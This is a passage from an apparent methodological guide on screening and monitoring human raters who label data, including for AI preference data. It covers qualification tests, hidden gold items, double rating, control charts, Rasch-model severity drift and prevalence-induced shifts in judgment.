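In a further task, workers who had passed the screening agreed with one another much more than workers who had met only the site's basic requirements. Both groups compared pairs of summaries and scored how much of the information in one also appeared in the other. Eight of the 12 screened workers finished all 30 sets within a week, with an alpha of 0.534. Alpha was 0.080 in the other group, of 276 workers. Those workers did about two sets each, so they also had less practice. However, alpha barely changed when the analysis included only those who had done at least three sets and taken enough time to read them, so lack of practice or haste probably does not explain most of the gap.

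Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve the unscreened labels afterwards with MACE, a statistical method that estimates each worker's competence from the labels themselves. Keeping only the best-rated fifth of workers raised alpha to 0.380. Because the discarded labels still had to be paid for, this cost $175 per worker by the researchers' accounting, compared with $27 for the screened group. A stricter cutoff raised alpha to 0.754 but left 12 of the 30 sets with no labels.

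High agreement among the workers who passed doesn't show that their scores were right. On 50 questions, their median scores had almost no correlation with those of experts (0.03). The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the data can't rule out a fairly strong relation in either direction. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the same expert judgments, which suggests that the experts' standard was at least learnable. In their preprint of *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues (2022) described their workers as "high-quality", while the published version calls them "high-agreement" and recommends an additional check of correctness.

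### Test scores and later accuracy

Exam scoring offers better evidence on whether a test predicts correct work, because raters' later scores can also be compared with expert scores. In *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring*, Ricker-Pedley (2011) had 45 raters score a 75-response test and then 100 more responses to a retired GRE writing question. Reviewers had settled the correct score for every response beforehand. Raters who were more accurate on the test were also more accurate afterwards, and longer tests predicted later accuracy better than shorter ones.

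Even a test of 10 responses had a "reasonable correlation" with later accuracy, according to Ricker-Pedley. It put 87% of raters on the same side of the pass mark as the 75-response test did, so the decision would have changed for about six of the 45. Like percent agreement between raters, the 87% figure doesn't account for chance agreement. If 80% of raters passed each test, two unrelated tests would still give the same decision 68% of the time. Ricker-Pedley concludes that such tests are useful for screening but calls for more research on pass marks and on scoring under less controlled conditions.

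*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) measures how strongly performance on a qualifying test relates to later accuracy under ordinary working conditions. The study covers 1,329 raters who scored short written answers from US school tests on a scale from 0 to 2. To qualify, a rater had to match the expert score on at least 70% of responses in one of two 10-response sets. Scoring a 0 as a 2, or the reverse, meant failing that set. During the work, the raters gave almost 645,000 scores to responses that experts had already scored, without knowing which responses these were.

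On average, a rater's score differed from the expert's by about 0.16 points, or 16 points of error per 100 responses. Each additional percentage point of accuracy in the qualification sets was associated with at most about 0.001 points less error per response, so a rater with perfect accuracy would be expected to make at most about three fewer points of error per 100 responses than one who averaged 70%. Raters who had confused a 0 with a 2 during qualification, but still passed on another set, made about two more points of error per 100 responses than others with the same qualification accuracy.

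These differences are small, but they probably understate how useful the test was, because the study leaves out everyone who failed, including applicants who were far below the standard. The results suggest that a project should use a short test to keep out people who clearly can't apply the rubric, but should not rank the people it admits by their scores. For example, it should not give someone the hardest items or check their work less often because they had a perfect score.

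The relation is weak partly because 10 responses are too few to measure a rater's accuracy well. Leaving aside the rule about confusing 0 and 2, a rater who matches the experts only 60% of the time has about a 62% chance of passing at least one of the two sets. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* cites *Rater Certification Tests* (Ricker-Pedley and Attali, 2019) for the point that short qualification tests generally have low reliability, so the same rater could easily get a different result on another day.

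Tests for classroom observers have the same problem, with even fewer items. *Monitoring Rater Quality in Observational Systems* reports that observers who score lessons against a rubric usually qualify on four or five videos. In the Measures of Effective Teaching project, a large US study, between 56% and 83% of observers passed within two attempts, depending on the rubric. The paper's analysis of the project's data found that a few scored lessons are not enough to estimate an observer's usual error precisely. If observers differ in which lessons they find difficult, an observer's accuracy on five lessons may be a poor predictor of accuracy on a sixth. The same may be true of people who qualify to rate AI responses on cooking questions and then label legal ones, so a test should cover the same variety of material as the work.

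### Objections to entrance tests

Qualification tests are worth keeping because the usual alternatives for choosing raters look worse. In the study of school tests, qualification results predicted later accuracy, while education, scoring experience and current work as a teacher did not. On MTurk, a near-perfect approval rate didn't keep out the 62 people who failed the attention check. But a qualification test may select people who are good at tests. Applicants know that someone is watching and that admission depends on the result, so they may take more care than they will on an ordinary afternoon. The worker who rushed through the endurance task fits this description. This is a good reason to make the test resemble the real task and to keep checking raters after admission.

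Applicants may also be paid little or nothing for taking a test. Zhang and colleagues paid $1 for the qualification task, or $2 an hour by their own figures, and the 174 people who didn't qualify earned nothing more. Lengthening a test improves its statistics but makes this problem worse, because each added item takes more of a rejected applicant's time.

The direct solution is to pay applicants a normal wage for the test, and testing in stages reduces the cost. The qualification stage cost $280 for 200 people and the endurance stage $234 for 26, including the site's fees. Giving all 200 the endurance task would have cost about $1,800. A project can also stop a test as soon as the result is certain. On a 40-item test with a pass mark of 32, nobody can pass after nine mistakes, and someone guessing between two options will make nine mistakes in about 18 items on average. Stopping there saves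 more than half of that person's time without changing the result.

The strongest objection to testing raters against expert labels is that it excludes people who read the rubric differently for good reasons, along with those who misunderstood it. The remaining raters will then agree with each other partly because the project selected them for agreeing with its experts. Zhang and colleagues took this risk with one of their six criteria, whether a summary captured the most important information in an article. They describe this criterion as the most subjective, and their three researchers agreed poorly when scoring it on the ten-point scale. Yet the qualification task required applicants to match the authors' answers on it and allowed only one mistake overall, so someone with a defensible view of what mattered in two of the articles could have failed.

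The test is meant to exclude people who won't apply a prescribed answer, but items left to raters' judgment shouldn't count toward the pass mark. A person has to tell the two cases apart, because an automatically marked exam records the same wrong answer whether the applicant disregarded the rubric or made a judgment it allows. When applicants narrowly fail, a tester can ask them to explain their choices and let the rubric's writers decide whether the text permits them. If it does, the writers should change the item or the rubric and admit the applicant.

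## Checks during the work: hidden test items and second ratings

Raters may take less care after admission than they did on the entrance test, so a project also has to check the work itself. It can mix gold items into the queue without marking them as tests, ask a second rater to label some of the same items independently, or have an expert review a sample and write down the reason for each correction. It can also put a rater's old items back into the queue, mainly to distinguish kinds of drift.

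### How a platform runs gold items

Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow*, part of the manual for a commercial annotation platform, explains how customers set up hidden test items. It gives no evidence that the product's features improve the labels.

A customer picks items from its own data and enters the right answer to each, with the reason for it. New raters take a quiz of these items, and those who reach the minimum accuracy start work. Test items then appear among the ordinary ones at an interval the customer sets. A rater whose accuracy falls below the same minimum has to stop, and the customer can discard the labels that rater has already produced.

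The customer also chooses whether raters see the correct answers afterwards. Showing the answers helps raters learn from their mistakes, but it also reveals which items were tests and lets raters pass the answers on. Customers who want to measure understanding should hide the answers, as CROWDAQ's exam does.

A running accuracy score can be slow to reflect a drop in a rater's accuracy. Suppose the minimum is 80% and the score counts every test item since the first day. A rater who has answered 100 test items with 90% accuracy and then drops to 70% will answer about 100 more before the score falls to 80%. If one item in twenty is a test, the rater will complete about 2,000 items at the lower accuracy in that time. If the rater's accuracy drops only to 80%, the score would never be expected to fall below the minimum. The project can avoid this by counting only recent test items, but then it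 has to decide how many to count.

### How many gold items it takes

Say a rater's accuracy has been 90% and the project wants to know if it falls to 80%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (the test's power) and will accept a 5% chance of flagging a rater whose accuracy is still 90%. The standard formula for the number of gold items is

n = [(1.645 · √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 · √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² = [(0.494 + 0.337) / 0.1]² ≈ 69

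The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% error rate and the 80% power. The square roots measure how much a single answer varies by chance at each level of accuracy. If one item in twenty is gold, the rater has to rate 69 × 20 = 1,380 items before the project has the 69 gold answers it needs.

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Gold items needed | Items of work, 1 in 20 gold | Items of work, 1 in 10 gold |
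|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 253 | 5,060 | 2,530 |
| 80% | 69 | 1,380 | 690 |
| 70% | 20 | 400 | 200 |

One person working full-time would need six to nine weeks to rate 1,380 pairs at the 10 to 15 minutes per pair that Lv and colleagues expected. Doubling the share of gold items would halve that time, but the project would pay for twice as many labels it can't use as new data. *Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017), which used crowdworkers to check statements that a program had extracted from databases, cites a recommended gold-item share of 10 to 20%.

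*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb from earlier research that requires far fewer control questions (gold items). Their number should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, so a rater would see their 69th gold item only after 4,761 labels. The rule comes from work on estimating how good each worker is, and a project that aims to detect changes in a single worker needs more gold items.

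The calculation above assumes that the project waits for all 69 answers before looking at any. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, uses each answer as it arrives. In one common type, the cumulative sum chart, each rater has a running total that starts at zero. A wrong answer to a gold item adds 6 points, a right answer subtracts 1, and the total never goes below zero. When it reaches 35, the project looks into that rater's work.

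The points reflect how strongly each answer suggests that accuracy has fallen. A wrong answer is twice as likely from a rater with 80% accuracy as from one with 90%, while a right answer is only slightly less likely (0.8 against 0.9). The logarithms of these two ratios are 0.69 and −0.12, or roughly 6 to −1. The score of a rater at 90% therefore drops by an average of 0.3 points per gold item and stays near zero, while the score of a rater at 80% rises by an average of 0.4.

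The next table compares this chart with a project that scores gold items in blocks of 69 and flags any rater who gets 12 or more wrong in a block. For a rater who stays at 90% accuracy, both methods raise a false alarm about once every 1,700 gold items. The table shows the average number of gold items between a fall in accuracy and the alarm, if the fall comes at the start of a block.

| Accuracy after the fall | Blocks of 69 | Running chart |
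|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92 | 73 |
| 70% | 69 | 31 |
| 50% | 69 | 15 |

The chart detects a large decline much sooner than the other method does, but a small decline only slightly sooner. If one item in twenty is a gold item, the chart would take about 300 items to detect a rater who has started guessing between two answers, instead of 1,380. Either method will regularly produce false alarms in a project with hundreds of raters, so an alarm is only a reason to look at the rater's recent mistakes.

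### Where gold items go wrong

A rater who can recognize the hidden test items can work carefully on those alone. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* warns that test items from a small pool repeat and that workers flag them. A rater who labels 100 items a day, 5 of them test items, would use up a pool of 50 test items in ten working days. By default, Appen limits how much work each rater can do based on the number of test items the customer has created.

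Raters may also pass test items by using a clue that the project's staff never noticed. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (Naderi and Cutler, 2025) describes a case from Microsoft, where crowdworkers compared processed video clips with the originals. The researchers invited back 26 workers whose earlier ratings had looked suspicious and gave them four versions of the gold items. Fifteen passed the original version, a version with the two clips swapped and a version with new file names. All fifteen failed the fourth version, in which the worse clips had been re-encoded so that their files were larger than the originals. They had apparently been checking the file size instead of watching the video.

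The effect on the data was large. Light compression should make no visible difference, so a lightly compressed clip should score about 0 on a scale from −3 to +3. It scored −1.6 with no gold items, −1.9 with the original gold items and −0.1 with new ones whose answers could not be guessed from file size. The original items may have made the ratings less accurate by removing careless workers and keeping the ones who cheated. Naderi and Cutler also added a second set of gold items that they did not use to decide whose work to keep. Submissions that passed the first set passed the second 97.5% of the time. This is better evidence that the screening worked than results on the first set, which submissions had to pass to be kept.

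Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that gold items for preference data should look like ordinary items and have near-certain answers. In one of their models, a rater judges a fraction θ of the items attentively and picks at random on the rest. If attentive people choose the gold answer with probability p, the rater's expected score is θp + (1 − θ)/2. When p is close to 1, scores range from 50% for someone who never pays attention to nearly 100% for someone who always does. When p is 0.7, they range only from 50% to 70%, which makes effort much harder to estimate. In experiments on the recruitment site Prolific, Liu and colleagues found that gold items chosen this way revealed raters' behavior better than the usual survey method of telling people to select a particular answer.

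But θ stands for effort, and obvious items reveal only inattention. To test understanding, a project also needs borderline items, such as the egg item, that the rubric's writers can answer with certainty but someone who has misread the rubric could easily get wrong. It makes sense to score the two kinds of item separately.

Wrong gold labels lower the scores of the most careful raters most. Suppose one gold label in ten is wrong and each item has two possible answers. A rater who is right 90% of the time then scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If the wrong labels all concern one clause of the rubric, raters who misread that clause will outscore those who understand it. Appen lets raters contest test items and shows the customer how often raters missed or contested each one. When the customer corrects or disables an item, the platform recalculates the scores, and raters who had failed because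 of that item can return to work. When most raters miss an item, the label may be wrong or most of the raters may share a misreading, and the rubric's writers have to decide which.

### A second rating

Gold items take experts' time to prepare and cover only the cases that someone anticipated. A second rating can check any item in the queue, including a kind of answer that no model gave in the first month. Because these are ordinary items, raters can't recognize them as tests.

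Double rating is a less precise check than gold items. Suppose two raters each choose the right one of two answers 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of items. If one of them falls to 80%, they agree on 0.72 + 0.02 = 74%. By the same formula as before, detecting that change takes 157 double-rated items, compared with 69 gold items. The drop in agreement also doesn't show which rater has changed. To find out, the project has to rotate partners and see whether one person's agreement has dropped with everyone.

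Second ratings are more useful when raters make mistakes independently, because comparing two ratings can't expose a misreading that both raters share. *The effects of feedback on observer reliability*, a laboratory experiment with people who coded behavior in pairs, found that partners agreed with each other significantly more than they agreed with the correct codes.

### Expert review and recorded interviews

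An expert who gives a reason for each correction can distinguish errors that look identical in a score. Suppose a response about boiling an egg gives a boiling point that is ten degrees off. If the rater's note calls this a serious mistake and the expert writes that it doesn't affect how the egg cooks, that single item shows that the rater misread the rubric. The expert may also find correct labels that a rater reached by applying the wrong rule, or a clause whose meaning the rubric's writers never settled. Experts should label each item before looking at the rater's choice, because seeing it might sway them. They are expensive, so they review only a small part of the work, and an expert who has misread the rubric will wrongly correct raters who understood it.

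Antidepressant trials use a related form of review. Clinicians at each trial site interview patients and score ten symptoms from 0 to 6 on a standard depression scale, the MADRS. In *Audio-digital recordings for surveillance in clinical trials of major depressive disorder*, Targum and Catania (2019) analyzed five trials in which the clinicians recorded these interviews. Remote raters scored 3,736 of the interviews from the recording and the clinician's notes, without knowing the site, the visit or the original score.

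The two averages were almost the same, 25.0 at the sites and 24.8 from the recordings. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between numerical scores on which 1 is perfect, was 0.947. It was that high partly because the patients ranged from almost free of symptoms to severely ill. At the screening visit, where patients were more alike, it was 0.749. In 249 interviews (6.7%) the two totals differed by more than 6 points, usually because the clinician had not followed the scoring conventions or had cut the interview too short to cover everything. The scores alone would not have shown which of these problems had occurred, and only the first concerns the rubric.

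Supervisors telephoned the clinicians whose scores were often far from the remote score, and almost all later scored closer to it. Three did not improve enough and had to leave their trials. These data are good evidence that recordings can locate a problem, but weaker evidence that the phone calls fixed it, because there was no comparison group and people selected for unusually large discrepancies tend to look better next time by chance alone. Targum and Catania also both worked for Bracket Global, which sells this kind of monitoring.

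Recordings also have limits as evidence, since the remote raters couldn't see the patients and one of the ten items is how sad a patient looks. Checking ratings is easier for an AI developer, because a reviewer can see exactly the prompt and answers the rater saw.

### Working when nobody seems to be checking

Raters may be more accurate when they know their work is being checked. In the early 1970s, psychologists tested this on observers who watched families and used codes to record actions such as crying, playing or praising. Reid (1970), in *Reliability assessment of observation data*, first checked his observers openly, then let them believe that nobody could check them while he kept checking secretly. Every observer became less accurate. Taplin and Reid (1973), in *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, report that accuracy fell by an average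 of 25 percentage points between the end of training and the first day of secret checks. The code had 33 categories and the observers had a median of six hours' training, so many of them may have had a weak grasp of it to begin with.

Taplin and Reid then tested whether expecting to be checked would prevent the fall. They trained 18 students to code a film of mothers and children until each student averaged at least 70% agreement with the correct codes for two days in a row. For the remaining sessions, six students expected no checks, six expected the researchers to check a random fifth of their sheets later, and six expected checks only in certain announced sessions. The researchers actually scored all 18 in every session. Average agreement with the correct codes fell from 81% in the last training session to 65% in the next one and stayed between 57% and 71% after that.

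The three groups did not differ significantly, although with six people in each, the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference. A rater who knows the queue contains gold items is in much the same position as the students who expected random checks, and that expectation didn't prevent their decline. A platform can also threaten to take work away from raters, which the students don't seem to have faced.

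Students who expected announced checks did better on the days of the checks than just before and after them. Reid and DeMaster, in *The Efficacy of the Spot-Check Procedure in Maintaining the Reliability of Data*, saw the same pattern in a pilot study of two pairs of observers, who agreed on 57% to 66% of entries on ordinary days and on 76% and 72% on the two check days. Partway through the study, the four observers happened to attend a psychology lecture that described Reid's original deception. Their agreement rose almost to the training standard that afternoon and dropped again the next day. Another pair, who expected no checks, fell from 82% agreement to 27% overnight.

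Raters who can return to the standard when they know they are being tested still know the rubric but have become less careful. A project can tell this carelessness from misunderstanding by comparing each rater's results on an announced test and on hidden gold items. A rater who does well on the test but badly on the hidden items probably understands the rubric, while one who does badly on both probably needs to learn it.

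The first drop may have other causes. Feedback stopped when training ended, and every student saw the film in the same order, so later segments may have been harder. Taplin and Reid found lower agreement on more complex segments (a correlation of −0.52). Neither explanation accounts for the improvement on check days, because the other two groups showed no significant rise in the same sessions.

Raters may also adjust to the person who checks them. In *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data*, Romanczyk, Kent and colleagues (1973) had two assessors use slightly different versions of a code and told the observers about only one of the assessors. The observers consistently agreed more with the assessor they knew about. Similarly, a rater who knows which colleague provides the second rating could drift toward that colleague's reading of the rubric, which would raise agreement, so it is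 safer to keep second raters anonymous.

*Coding of interactions* found no such decline in secret checks of eight observers, who had 150 hours of training and then met the project director every week to discuss unusual cases and their own performance. These observers had about 25 times as much training as Reid's, as well as the weekly meetings, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

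## Kinds of drift and how to tell them apart

A rater's labels can change even when the rater still knows the rubric, as happened with the students in Taplin and Reid's study who did better on days when checks were announced. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* describes rater drift as a change in how raters "interpret and use" the scoring criteria. Only a change in interpretation is a change in understanding. A project that retrains its raters whenever their labels change will spend much of the retraining time teaching them what they already know.

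### Seven ways for labels to change

The examples in the table come from an imaginary project in which raters score answers from 1 to 7 or compare them in pairs.

| What changes | Example | Is it a change in understanding? |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | A rater starts giving every answer about half a point less than before | Sometimes |
| Weights on the criteria | A rater who used to put accuracy first begins to favor longer answers | Yes, if the rubric sets the priorities |
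| Use of the scale | A rater who once used the whole scale retreats to 3, 4 and 5 | Usually not |
| Care | A rater stops checking the figures in an answer | No |
| The whole group's reading (consensual drift) | All the raters come to treat a ten-degree error as serious | Usually |
| Rubric version | The developer adds that "minor" refers to consequences | No, but raters who miss the addition will now misread the rule |
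| Mix of items | A new chat model makes fewer gross errors, so raters record fewer | No, unless the new mix also moves the raters' own standard |

Drift in severity is the hardest kind to classify. If a rater starts giving a 4 to the kind of answer that used to get a 5, a trainer can ask them to compare the answer with the rubric's example of a 5. A rater who sees that the two are equally good and corrects the score still understands the standard. If they defend the 4 with a rule that isn't in the rubric, their interpretation of the rubric has changed.

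A rater who starts to weigh criteria differently is misreading the rubric only if the rubric sets the priorities, as OpenAI's instructions for its final evaluations did. If the rubric leaves the weighting to the rater, the rater's opinion has changed.

Raters may start scoring near the middle of a scale even when they understand the criteria. On a scale from 1 to 7, a 4 is never more than three points from the expert's score, so a rater whose supervisor complains about large discrepancies can avoid trouble by giving 4s.

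Drift is consensual when a group of raters changes together, for example by becoming more severe or by weighting the criteria differently. It can start when one rater argues at a weekly meeting that an error in a basic fact is never minor and persuades the others.

### Measuring severity over time

Exam researchers often estimate severity with the many-facet Rasch model, in which a score depends on the work, the task and the rater. With a separate severity for each period, the model is

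log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − β_t − d_k

P_k is the probability that the rater gives score k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the score just below it. θ is the examinee's ability or, in AI development, the quality of the answer. δ is the difficulty of the task, β_t is the rater's severity in period t, and d_k is the threshold for the step from k − 1 to k.

Suppose the right-hand side is 0 in the first month, so a rater deciding between a 4 and a 5 has a 0.50 probability of choosing the 5. If severity then rises by 0.3 and nothing else changes, the log-odds fall to −0.3 and the probability to 1/(1 + e^0.3) ≈ 0.43. The rater now gives a 4 to about seven more of every hundred such answers, a change nobody would notice by looking at a few of them.

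An analyst can estimate β_t separately for each period, but each estimate then depends on that period's scores alone and moves up and down by chance. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, links adjacent periods by assuming that a rater's severity usually stays close to what it was in the period before:

β_t ~ N(β_(t−1), τ)

A rater's severity in period t follows a normal distribution whose mean is their severity in the previous period and whose standard deviation is τ. Each rater has their own τ, which is close to zero for a steady rater and larger for one who drifts.

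Say a rater's severity was 0 in the first month, and the second month's scores alone put it at 0.6, with a standard error of 0.3. If we treat the first figure as exact and ignore later months, the combined estimate for a steady rater with a τ of 0.1 is 0.6 × 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.06, so we attribute nearly all of the apparent change to chance. For a rater with a τ of 0.5, the combined estimate is about 0.44.

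In Uto's simulations, linking the periods made the severity estimates more accurate, most of all when only two raters scored each essay. The simulated raters drifted in the way the model assumes, which favored the model. Uto also had 15 raters score 134 student essays over four days and told five of them to score in a biased way. One of the five became harsher every day, one became more lenient and one alternated. The estimates reproduced all three patterns. However, the analyst has to choose in advance how much drift to expect. When Uto assumed very little drift, the estimated changes tended to shrink, especially when few raters scored each essay.

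Severity figures from different papers may also be on different scales. Uto multiplies the right-hand side of the model by the conventional constant 1.7, so a 0.3 rise in severity on that scale lowers a probability of 0.50 to about 0.38.

When a rater retreats to the middle and becomes reluctant to use the ends of the scale, the outer thresholds move further apart. On a scale from 1 to 5 with thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and with difficulty and severity at 0, an answer two units better than average gets a 5 about 57% of the time. If the outer thresholds move to −3 and 3, the same answer gets a 5 about 23% of the time. The chance that an answer two units worse than average gets a 1 falls by the same amount. If the project has equal numbers of both kinds of answer, the rater's average score stays the same, so a manager who watches only averages will miss the change.

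Uto estimated separate thresholds for each rater and could identify one who was instructed to give mainly 2s, 3s and 4s. Uto treated those thresholds as fixed over time, so an analyst checking whether a rater increasingly favors middle scores would have to estimate them for each period.

### Drift in pairwise choices

Much preference data consists of choices between two answers, and a uniform rise in severity has no effect on these. Let u_A and u_B be the values a rater places on the two answers, and let the rater choose A with probability σ(u_A − u_B), using the same function as a reward model. If the rater marks every answer down by an amount s, the difference becomes

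(u_A − s) − (u_B − s) = u_A − u_B

and the choice is as likely as before. Severity matters again if raters score answers one at a time or can reject both, as they could in *HelpSteer3-Preference*.

A change in the weights a rater gives to accuracy and length doesn't cancel out when the rater compares two answers. Suppose the rater favors accurate answers and longer ones, and answer A is one unit more accurate than answer B but one unit shorter. With a weight of 2 on accuracy and 1 on length, A's advantage is 2 − 1 = 1, and the rater chooses A with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73. If the weights drift to 1.5 and 1.5, A's advantage falls to 0 and the probability falls to 0.50.

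A rater who had begun to guess would also move toward 0.50 on this pair, so telling the two apart requires looking at other kinds of pairs.

| Pair | Weights 2 and 1 | Weights 1.5 and 1.5 | Weights 2 and 1, guessing on half the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is more accurate and shorter | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| A is more accurate and longer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| A is equally accurate and longer | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.62 |

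When a rater starts guessing, their probability of choosing either answer moves closer to 0.50 on every pair. A rater who starts giving more weight to length is as decisive as before when the more accurate answer is also the longer one, but is more likely than before to choose the longer of two equally accurate answers.

A single severity figure can hide drift that differs by trait. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, the scoring company Measurement Inc.'s summary of its own research, reports that essay scoring became slightly more severe or moderately more lenient over time, depending on the trait.

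### Trend scoring and hidden repeats

The Rasch model can't always separate a change in the raters from a change in the items. If every rater becomes 0.3 more severe in a month when the answers are also 0.3 better, the scores stay the same. Uto's raters each read the essays in a different random order, so each day's batch was probably of similar quality. But an AI developer may collect answers from a new version of its chat model every month, so quality and severity can change together. To separate the two, the developer needs to have some of the same items rated every month.

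In trend scoring, a project mixes items that raters labeled in an earlier period into the current queue and compares the new labels with the old. Exam programs do this when they reuse a question. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess explain in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* that the second group of scorers rescores a sample of papers from the first administration.

Hidden repeats are a narrower version, in which each rater gets items they labeled long enough ago to have forgotten. Say that in month 1 raters judged whether each of 100 randomly chosen answers met the rubric's accuracy standard, and passed 70. In month 6 the project hides the same answers in the queue. The table gives one possible result of trend scoring and two of hidden repeats.

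| Who relabels the 100 answers | Pass to fail | Fail to pass | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any current rater (trend scoring) | 12 | 3 | 85 |
| The original rater, if newcomers brought a different reading | 3 | 3 | 94 |
| The original rater, if the original raters changed their reading | 12 | 3 | 85 |

Under trend scoring, the old and new labels match on 85 answers and differ on 15, with 12 changes in one direction and 3 in the other. This imbalance suggests drift, because ordinary inconsistency should turn about as many passes into failures as failures into passes. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3.5% of the time. Hidden repeats then show whether individual raters changed or new ones arrived with a different reading of the rubric. Careless raters would also contradict their old labels, but usually in both directions.

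If most of the 12 answers contain a harmless slip, like the boiling point in the egg item, the raters have probably changed their reading of "minor". If the answers have nothing in common, the raters have more likely become stricter overall. Neither method shows which labels are right, because the raters may have misread the rule in month 1 and learned it since. The people who wrote the rubric should therefore label the disputed answers without seeing the earlier labels.

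The project also has to choose the old items carefully, because taking 50 passes and 50 failures can create the appearance of drift. Suppose 80% of all answers meet the standard, and raters judge any answer correctly 90% of the time in both months. In month 1 they pass 74% of the answers, and about 31% of those they fail actually met the standard. When they relabel the old items in month 2, they correct many of these mistakes. They pass about 44 of the 50 old passes and about 17 of the 50 old failures, so the pass rate seems to rise from 50% to 61% even though the raters' accuracy has not changed.

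A random sample avoids the problem. The project can also weight the two groups by their original shares, which gives 0.74 × 0.878 + 0.26 × 0.346 ≈ 0.74, the original pass rate. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) compared the usual analysis with one that accounts for how papers were selected, and found that only the second worked.

Agreement among current raters would not have revealed the drift. If they all moved from the consequence reading to the strict one between months 1 and 6, they would agree on the egg item as well at the end as at the start. In the Rasch model, agreement between two raters depends mainly on the gap between their severities, which stays the same if both rise by the same amount. Agreement can improve during consensual drift if raters who began with different readings settle on the same one.

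Gold items can reveal consensual drift if the rubric's writers fixed the labels before the drift began. Gold items added later may not reveal it if the experts who label them attend the same meetings as the raters and have also changed how they read the rubric.

### When errors become rare

A change in the mix of items changes the share of each label even if raters apply the rubric as before. If a new chat model makes half as many factual errors, careful raters should record about half as many. But a new mix can also change the threshold raters use for assigning a label.

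*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) showed in seven experiments that what people count as an example of a category can change with how common the examples are. In the first experiment, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other, that share began to fall after 200 dots and eventually reached 6%. As blue dots became rare, this second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the first group's judgments hardly changed.

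The shift also occurred when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer or asked them to be consistent. Offering $10 to the five most consistent people reduced the shift but did not eliminate it. When blue dots became more common instead, participants narrowed their category of blue.

In the experiment closest to rubric-based rating, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. For some students, the share of proposals that other people had rated unethical fell from a third to about 4%. These students began to reject more of the ambiguous proposals, which included one to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it actually causes itching.

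A rater may face similar conditions when a chat model improves from month to month. After weeks without a dangerous error, a boiling point that is ten degrees off may start to look serious, and a rater who had judged errors by their consequences could become a strict rater without deciding to. But Levari and colleagues gave their participants no written standard, and a rubric with definitions and examples might prevent this shift.

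An experiment in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) suggests that definitions and examples may not be enough to prevent drift. Participants read descriptions of rounded shapes called Boubas and bumpy ones called Kikis, saw examples of both and then sorted new shapes. Those who began without feedback widened the Bouba category when Boubas became rare. The examples were fairly clear cases, so borderline ones might have prevented this.

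The effect reversed when Lyu and colleagues told participants after every item whether they were right. These participants narrowed the category as its members became rare. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "yes" less often and compensate by saying it more, while people with feedback notice they are making too many false alarms and say it less. If this applies to annotation, raters who see the correct answer after each gold item could become more forgiving as errors grow rare, while raters who never see it could become stricter. The effect of feedback may be weaker there, because raters get it on only a small share of items.

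The widening effect is also less dependable in other kinds of judgment. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found only a small effect when people judged which symptoms amounted to an illness. In *Hip fracture or not?*, a study of people reading X-rays, novices were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while experts were less willing.

Raters often have to find an error in a long answer before they can judge it, and people tend to become more reluctant to report things they rarely find. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, in which people look for targets such as weapons in baggage images. When targets were rare, people were much less inclined to report one, and the shift was larger when they got feedback after every trial. Smaller studies reported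 larger shifts, so the average may be an overestimate. Reading is a different task, but the same rater could plausibly become both too quick to call an obvious slip serious and too likely to miss a hidden one.

These experiments are a reason to scatter trend items through the ordinary queue. A block of old answers would recreate the earlier share of gross errors, and raters might return to their old standard until the block ended.

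### When the rubric changes during the work

Agreement is especially hard to interpret when the rubric changes while raters are still learning it. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) had annotators search tweets about immigration and COVID-19 for enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. While the guidelines were being developed, three students labeled four sets of 36 to 40 tweets, working alone on each set and then meeting to discuss it. Krippendorff's alpha for whether a tweet contained an enthymeme was 0.018 on the first set, barely better than chance, and 0.454 on the third.

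Pastor and Oostdijk link the rise to two additions to the guidelines. Annotators had to write out the premises and conclusion of each argument from the second set on, and the third set came with a more precise definition of which political claims counted. Both rules could well have helped, but the students were also gaining practice, and each set contained different tweets. The meetings may also have led the students to interpret the guidelines the same way, whether or not it was the intended way. Because each set had so few tweets, some of the change could also be due to chance. We can't tell from alpha alone how much each of these contributed.

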